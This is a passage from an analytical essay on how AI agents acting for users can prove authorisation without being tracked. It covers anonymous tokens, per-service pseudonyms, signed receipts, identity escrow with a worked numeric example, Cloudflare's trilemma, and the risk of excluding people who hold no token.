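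A conversation's title can help companies track a user even when the tokens are well protected. Chat services usually write the title automatically, and for Wednesday's errand it might be "Same-day flight for job interview". MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026) reports that Grok's titles went to Meta, TikTok, X and Google along with the advertising cookie that tracks the user from site to site. A company that receives the titles of all four errands with the same cookie can link them without receiving any tokens. Some services also published conversations at addresses that anyone could open, so a tracker that received the address could read the whole conversation.

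None of this proves that trackers read conversations. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner criticised IMDEA's first announcement in May as overdramatic and quoted its admission that there was no evidence yet of trackers doing so. ndurner also argued that, of the four services covered at that point, only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity had sent trackers an address that could open a conversation. That correction is fair for full conversations, but a tracker that receives a conversation's title can learn something about it without opening it.

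The number of trackers a study finds also depends on what it counts. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), which examined 20 chatbots, found that Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. The IMDEA study found trackers in all nine of its services, including Gemini and Meta AI. *Tracking Conversations* looked only at websites and treated domains with the same owner as the chatbot separately, which may explain part of the difference. It also found that ChatGPT's pages sent analytics data to chatgpt.com itself. A tester who looks only for requests to other companies' domains would miss that, and wouldn't see where the data went next.

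So the matching test also needs to record traffic at a third place, the page or app where the user instructs the agent. The tester enters a task containing a made-up word, then searches all outgoing traffic for that word, the conversation's title and address, and anything that identifies the user. An operator can prevent most of these leaks by keeping outside scripts off any page that shows a task, leaving titles out of page addresses and analytics, and requiring a login to open a conversation.

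## Choosing a scheme that still limits abuse and settles disputes

A job board that accepts anonymous tokens gives up a useful identifier. Unless it gets something in return, it may refuse agents or require an account before showing any listings. The designer therefore has to know what services do with a stable handle, which is any value that lets them recognise a returning user.

Services can use identifiers to block a single abuser without blocking everyone else who uses the same hosted agent. They also want to recognise returning customers. A pharmacy, for instance, can worry less about a repeat order from an account that has bought the same medicine for two years.

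Services also need evidence to settle disputed purchases. If a customer tells their bank that they never ordered a flight, the bank may take the money back from the airline unless the airline can show the order was genuine. When customers book for themselves, the airline can point to a device and a network address it has seen before, but a hosted agent hides both.

### What Cloudflare and Google ask for

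In November 2026, Cloudflare turned these complaints into a general rule, the Intermediation Principle. Under this principle, the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". According to Rijo, Bryan Becker's post for the company lists 14 problems that agents cause, nearly all of them for sites.

There is a good case for the rule. Someone banned from an auction site for not paying shouldn't be able to get back in by sending an agent. The user gets convenience and the operator gets a subscription fee, while a shop that never chose to deal with agents pays for disputed orders. Agents also work around the clock and in parallel, so an abusive user can do far more damage with them than by hand. Sites could block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask visitors to switch them off, but Becker expects this to stop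 working once most traffic comes from agents.

But the same rule also limits what services can demand, because it protects the relationship a user would have had with one site. A person who reads the job board in a private browser window gives it a network address and a temporary cookie, and the pharmacy isn't involved. If the job board then requires a permanent identifier from the person's agent, it gets more than it had before. Applied evenly, the Intermediation Principle supports a handle at the clinic but not at the job board.

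Google made a narrower request in *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for an IETF meeting. It asked agent platforms to separate their users' traffic under pseudonyms so that its reCAPTCHA service, which assesses for many websites whether a visitor is likely to be abusive, can track each pseudonym's reputation. Google said it neither needs nor wants to know who the users are. It argued that without this separation, a few bad users lower the whole platform's reputation and honest users suffer for it.

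Google doesn't specify whether a user's pseudonym should differ between sites. Privacy depends on this, because a provider that checks visitors for both the job board and the pharmacy could use a shared pseudonym to link a user's visits to the two sites.

According to the slides, Google would also like a feedback loop for telling a platform that a particular interaction was bad. The job board could do the same by sending the operator the reference number of an abusive request. The operator could then find and suspend the account without the job board ever needing a handle.

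### What signed receipts can settle

A ban at one shop hardly affects a cheat who can start afresh at the next. If the shops shared an identifier for each customer, the second could refuse someone the first had caught, so many people assume that accountability requires an identifier that services share.

Most complaints concern only one service, and a per-service identifier is enough to block an account there. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, which differs from site to site, already works this way. An issuer can limit copying with a quota. To settle a disputed purchase, the service needs evidence about that order rather than the customer's history.

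*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends limiting the action itself: a spending cap, a new request for the person to confirm, a receipt and a way to undo. These measures protect a service even when it can't tell that an agent is acting, which will happen often because an agent inside the user's own browser can look exactly like the user.

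A receipt for Wednesday's flight could consist of three signed messages:

```
offer     airline signs      offer 7731: return flight, 180 euros, refundable
order     user's key signs   accept offer 7731
receipt   airline signs      offer 7731 booked, free cancellation for 24 hours
```

Each message includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can swap in a different offer later. The user's phone and the airline both keep all three messages. If the user uses their key only at the airline, the receipt contains nothing that other services can match to their own records.

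If the user denies placing the order, the airline can show the signature on it, and if the airline refuses a refund, the user can show the offer. If the agent ignored an instruction to fly in the morning, the messages show that the airline sold exactly what the order accepted. The dispute is then between the user and the operator, whose task log contains the instruction. This addresses much of Cloudflare's complaint, because the airline has evidence that someone else made the mistake.

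How much a signed order proves depends on who holds the signing key. If the key is on the operator's servers, the signature shows only that the operator's system placed the order, and a hijacked agent could produce a valid signature. For expensive purchases, the user's phone should sign the order after the user confirms the price.

The law on responsibility is also still developing. In August 2026, a US appeals court held that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agent, does the "accessing", according to Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt, though it can be hard to say which person. A receipt can show who authorised an order, but a court may still have to decide who is responsible for the result.

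Some abuse can be prevented with a better rule, without any identifier. In *Agents vs ecommerce*, Doctorow (2026) mentions agents that keep renewing a "temporary" hold on a used item so that nobody else can buy it. The shop could allow one hold per item per day, regardless of who requests it. A limit per user would fail as soon as the abuser opened a second account.

### Abuse spread thinly over many services

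A shared identifier is more useful against abuse that no single service can see. A thief with 5,000 stolen card numbers could try one at each of 5,000 shops. Each shop would see one failed payment, which also happens with honest customers. If one company checked visitors for all the shops and saw the same pseudonym at each, it would see 5,000 failures under that pseudonym.

A quota that covers all services can slow the thief without revealing where users go. If an issuer gives each account 100 tokens a day, 5,000 attempts take 50 days. But the research agents that Jeong and colleagues tested visited 70 to 140 domains per query, so an honest user could run out of tokens on one query. Separate tokens for risky actions would work better. Few honest users would notice a limit of 20 payment attempts a day, but the thief would need 250 days. By then, the banks should have cancelled many of the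 cards.

The operator of a hosted agent can also count complaints. If shops report each failed payment, the operator can see that the failures all came from one account, and it learns little that it didn't already know. If the agent runs on the user's laptop, the reports would tell the operator where the user shops. A shared Moderator, as in the token project PACT, suits a laptop agent better because it can lower the user's hidden balance without showing the shops which visits came from the same user.

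Shared penalties also cause problems, as Cloudflare found when it sketched a scheme that pairs ARC credentials with ordinary single-use tokens. If one site withdraws a user's access in that scheme, the user loses access everywhere. The site might have done so because an agent ignored its robots.txt, a file that asks programs to stay away from certain pages, even though other sites would have accepted the same request. The site also has to decide based on one request, while many attacks only become visible over several. A hidden balance is more forgiving because a site can deduct a little for each suspicious request and wait to see whether a pattern emerges. Even with a balance, sites should share penalties for failed payments with stolen cards but not for disputes over robots.txt.

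### Users who obtain several credentials

A blocked user can come back with a new credential. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes this weakness in China's proposed identity layer, where platforms can't ban a person who can register new agents, and a reputation earned with one agent doesn't carry over to the next. Per-service pseudonyms have the same weakness wherever new accounts are easy to create.

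Sharing identifiers between services doesn't stop one person from getting several, because someone with five email accounts can get five shared identifiers as easily as five private ones. Only making credentials scarce helps. If a credential costs 5 euros and the job board cuts off each one after 200 copied listings, copying 100,000 listings takes 500 credentials, or 2,500 euros. That would put off a hobbyist but perhaps not a competitor.

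An issuer could go further by checking passports and giving each person only one credential. If pseudonyms are derived from that credential's secret, a user banned from the job board couldn't return under a new one, and the airline still couldn't recognise the user. The ban ends when the credential expires, unless the issuer makes people keep the same secret when they renew.

This is a strong remedy with serious drawbacks. The issuer has to keep a list of everyone it has served, people without the right documents are excluded, and anyone a service bans by mistake can return only through an appeal. It may suit a marketplace where fraudulent sellers keep coming back, but it's far too strict for reading job adverts.

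No identifier helps if the trouble comes from many people who each do something legitimate. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. Residents have a right to object, so there may be nobody to block, and the municipality needs a faster way to handle objections.

Accountability depends mostly on credentials that are hard to replace and on someone counting uses and complaints. An identifier shared across services would catch some patient abusers whom quotas and complaints miss. But it would also let services link every honest user's activity, and serious abusers have the most reason to buy or steal a new one.

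### Is Cloudflare's third pairing impossible?

Cloudflare describes the underlying conflict as a trilemma: access to websites can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but "pick two".

- **Decentralised and anonymous** is the web's default. A blocked visitor can open a new account and carry on with a clean record.
- **Decentralised and accountable** covers logins through another company, which require an account and reveal the user's activity to that company.
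- **Anonymous and accountable** needs governance, meaning rules about who may vouch for users and consequences for those who do it badly. According to Cloudflare, no widely deployed system achieves both for the same actor.

The cryptography for the third pairing exists. Anonymous Credit Tokens, for example, let a service cut off an abuser it can't identify. But deployment requires agreement on which issuers to trust, and there is none yet.

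Cloudflare says the closest precedent is the system of certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Many companies issue certificates, public logs expose bad ones, and an issuer that breaks the rules faces consequences. This is decent evidence that such governance can work. It is weaker evidence about anonymity, because a certificate names the site that holds it. The system is also only partly decentralised, because a few browser makers decide which issuers to trust.

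Getting all three properties in full seems impossible. If anybody can issue credentials and every service must accept them, an abuser can issue themselves a new one after each ban, and services won't notice because the credentials are anonymous. To prevent this, services have to be able to reject issuers, but each rejection makes the system less open. Cloudflare also calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web, so it is looking for an acceptable degree of all three. PACT attempts this, but nobody has yet shown that it works at scale.

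The trilemma also leaves out whom a user is anonymous to. The operator can know who a user is, and suspend their account, without the job board knowing their identity. This gives up less than the trilemma suggests, but the operator then holds users' names.

### Three ways to find out who it was

Suspending an account isn't enough if someone used an agent to defraud a pharmacy or threaten a clinic's staff, because the victim or the police may need that person's name.

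The quickest way to identify a user is for the operator to name them in response to a complaint, but this is also the easiest to abuse. An employer could invent a complaint to find out which of its employees has been looking for another job. Bribed or careless staff at the operator could also hand over names. An operator should therefore warn or suspend users after a complaint but not name them.

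Alternatively, the operator can wait for a court order. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* (2026) suggests moving the names to "identity trusts", regulated intermediaries such as banks. A trust knows which person is behind an agent and discloses that person's identity only under legal process, as a bank does with customer records. SpruceID sells identity systems to governments, so it has an interest in the idea, but separating the names from the record of visits is sensible. The main danger is a government that demands records in bulk or controls its courts. A victim may also need a court in another country, or find that the operator has already deleted the record under its privacy rules.

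The remaining option, identity escrow, puts the name in every visit but locks it. The agent encrypts the user's number so that only a named authority can read it, and proves in zero knowledge that this is the number in the signed credential. Here is a small example with numbers that wrap around at 101. The authority's private key is 7, and its public key is 2⁷ = 128, which wraps around to 27. The user's number is 12, and the agent picks a new random number *r* for each visit:

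| | *r* | 2^*r* | 12 × 27^*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 5 | 32 | 64 |
| Pharmacy | 6 | 64 | 11 |

The services record only the last two columns, which don't show that both rows belong to one user. To open the airline's record, the authority computes 32⁷, which wraps around to 39, then divides 64 by 39 in the same wraparound arithmetic to get 12.

Two bodies can also split the key so that neither can open the record alone. If a court holds 3 and a privacy regulator holds 4, the court computes 32³, which wraps around to 44, and the regulator computes 32⁴, which wraps around to 95. Multiplying 44 by 95 and wrapping around gives 39 again.

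Escrow is still the most dangerous of the three. One key opens every record, including those of people nobody has complained about, so a thief or a government that gets the key can identify the users in any log it obtains. A later government could also widen the list of offences. This kind of encryption doesn't resist quantum computers, so an attacker with one could eventually read old logs without the key, and users would lose the lasting anonymity that a plain BBS proof offers.

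An authority can do harm without disclosing anyone's name. In the Chinese design, the registry can cut off all of one person's agents this way, a power that *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls a "pseudonymous kill switch". The paper doesn't specify which agencies may ask for names, how a blocked person can appeal, or whether anyone publishes how often officials use these powers. A designer should settle these questions before building an escrow system.

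For most delegation schemes, suspension after a complaint and disclosure after a court order should be enough. Escrow makes the most sense for serious acts, but a pharmacy or bank usually knows the customer's name already, so escrow adds little there.

### A technique for each kind of visit

According to SpruceID, an agent that buys a regulated financial product may need a strong link to a person, while one that researches a topic on a public website may have no reason to reveal who sent it. The table covers the cases between these two. In every row, the operator of a hosted agent can also link visits.

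| Kind of visit | Technique | Who can still link | Abuse control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | No user credential; at most the operator's shared signature | Observers who match network addresses, timing or wording | Limits per product and on total load |
| Free use under a quota | Anonymous tokens, or credit tokens if the service must be able to withdraw access | The same observers | The quota, a falling balance, complaints to the operator |
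| An account | A pseudonym and a key for that service alone | The service over time; the issuer, if it can compute the pseudonym | Blocking the pseudonym; one credential per person where bans must last |
| A purchase with delivery | The same, plus proof that the spending limit covers the price | Anyone else who holds the name, address or card reference; the card network | Confirmation on the phone, signed receipts, a time limit for cancelling |
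| A regulated act | The facts that the law requires, for that service alone | Anyone else who holds the name; authorities with access to the records | Identity checks, an audit record, a court order |

Each row adds identifying information only when the visit requires it. One website can fall into several rows. The job board could make its listings public, offer free search under a quota, and require an account to apply. The service should apply a stricter row only when the user reaches a step that needs it.

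An agent on the user's device might not disclose that it is an agent, so the measures in the last column have to work without its cooperation. This is another reason to prefer limits on actions, such as a cancellation period, over limits that depend on recognising agents.

### The four errands before and after

With the original tokens, all four services received `user-48213` and `agent-7f2c`. The next table shows what changes if the designer follows the choices above and the agent generates a new task ID for each service.

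| Service | Before | After | What can still link the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Shared user and agent IDs, patient's name | Pseudonym `a91c` with its own key, patient's name | Name and date of birth |
| Job board | Shared user and agent IDs | Three anonymous tokens, no account, no facts from the other errands | Timing and wording |
| Airline | Shared IDs, passenger's name, card reference, exact spending limit | Pseudonym `3d56`, passenger's name, proof that the limit covers the fare, signed receipt | Name and date of birth |
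| Pharmacy | Shared IDs, patient's name, address, card reference | Pseudonym `c8f2`, patient's name, prescription, address, signed receipt | Name, date of birth and address |

Before the change, any two of the four services could join their records exactly, so all six pairs were linkable. Afterwards, the clinic, airline and pharmacy can still match names, so three pairs remain linkable. The three pairs that include the job board no longer share an identifier. The user has the most to lose from those links, since the employer mustn't find out about the job search.

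The services keep most of what they wanted. The clinic recognises its patient, the job board can cut off someone who copies its listings, and the airline and the pharmacy have better evidence of an order than a network address they recognise. But the job board can no longer tailor results to past searches, and the user has to confirm two purchases on their phone. If the agent is hosted, its operator can still link all four visits.

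### What operators, services and standards bodies would have to do

Operators need to give services a way to send complaints. A complaint should include the request's reference number and describe what went wrong, and the operator should tell the service whether it acted. Without that reply, services will keep asking for an identifier so that they can act themselves. Operators should also publish how many complaints they receive and how many accounts they suspend, because services have good reason to refuse tokens from an operator that never suspends anyone.

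Services have to stop asking for an account when a quota would be enough. They also need limits that apply equally to agents and people, such as a cancellation period or a cap on holds.

Standards bodies could define the format of complaints and receipts, and give users a way to pass on their choices. *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that neither the Model Context Protocol nor Agent2Agent has a privacy field. A user who has opted out of data sharing with one agent therefore has no standard way to tell the next agent in the chain. A field meaning "don't link this to other visits" would be easy to ignore, so it couldn't replace unlinkable tokens, but it could help a regulator show that a company knew what the user wanted.

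Who writes the standards also matters. Cloudflare has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take its ideas to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that the coalition's members are unnamed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of them represent users.

### Who gains from tracking

Some services would want identifiers even if there were no abuse. Flanagan points out that agents challenge some business models when they compare prices and complete purchases without the user ever seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. According to Doctorow, many online shops make money by hiding the real price until late in the purchase or by using personal data to set it, and they are blocking agents partly because automated comparison would expose this.

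He overstates the point when he attributes all profit growth at the largest firms to such methods, and the temporary holds in his article are a fair reason for shops to be wary of agents. But firms do have an incentive to use these methods. An airline that knew about the job interview would know that this passenger has to fly on Wednesday, and could charge more.

Operators and intermediaries also gain. The operator of a hosted agent learns more about its users from every visit the agent makes. Cloudflare's arguments may be right, but it also has a business interest in a rule under which sites need more information about agents' users, because it sells tools for managing agents.

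Doctorow has long criticised plans that only work if everybody else sets aside their own interests. Private delegation could easily become such a plan, because services that profit from linking users' activity won't stop just because a better token exists. They might stop if the law requires it, if receipts save them more in disputed payments than tracking earns, or if a large operator refuses to send them customers otherwise.

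### When proof becomes a condition of entry

Asking users for a private proof is better than tracking them with an identifier, but asking for no proof is better still. Cloudflare warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A site that accepts only tokens from attested devices shuts out people with older devices, and requiring proof of an Apple or Google account excludes anyone who uses neither.

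This can happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose a site has 100,000 honest visitors and 1,000 abusive ones, and abusers never have tokens:

| Honest visitors with a token | Honest visitors without one | Abusive share of visitors without a token |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 1.1% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 16.7% |

These 5,000 people haven't changed their behaviour, but they now look 15 times as suspicious. Blocking visitors without tokens is a reasonable choice for any one site, but if most sites do the same, these people lose access to much of the web. They would include users of old phones and unusual browsers, as well as archivists and researchers whose software has no account anywhere.

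Access to tokens depends largely on who may issue them. TechSpot reported that PACT's backers have in mind sites with strong knowledge of "personhood". People without a long-standing account at such a site may struggle to get a token. Government credentials won't solve this problem soon. SpruceID estimates that over 840 million people are now eligible for cryptographic credentials in a digital wallet, up from about 65 million in 2021. That is still only about one person in ten worldwide.

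Cloudflare proposes testing any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still access the web. It says "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works. This is a good test, but it would require the companies building the system to stop their own work.

A designer can build part of the test into the scheme. Visitors without a token should get slower service instead of a refusal. This service should have a fixed share of the site's capacity, so that abusers can overload it but not the rest of the site. At least one issuer should require neither a particular device nor an identity document, such as a public library that hands out a few tokens a day in person. Some abusers will use these routes too, and the site has to plan for that.
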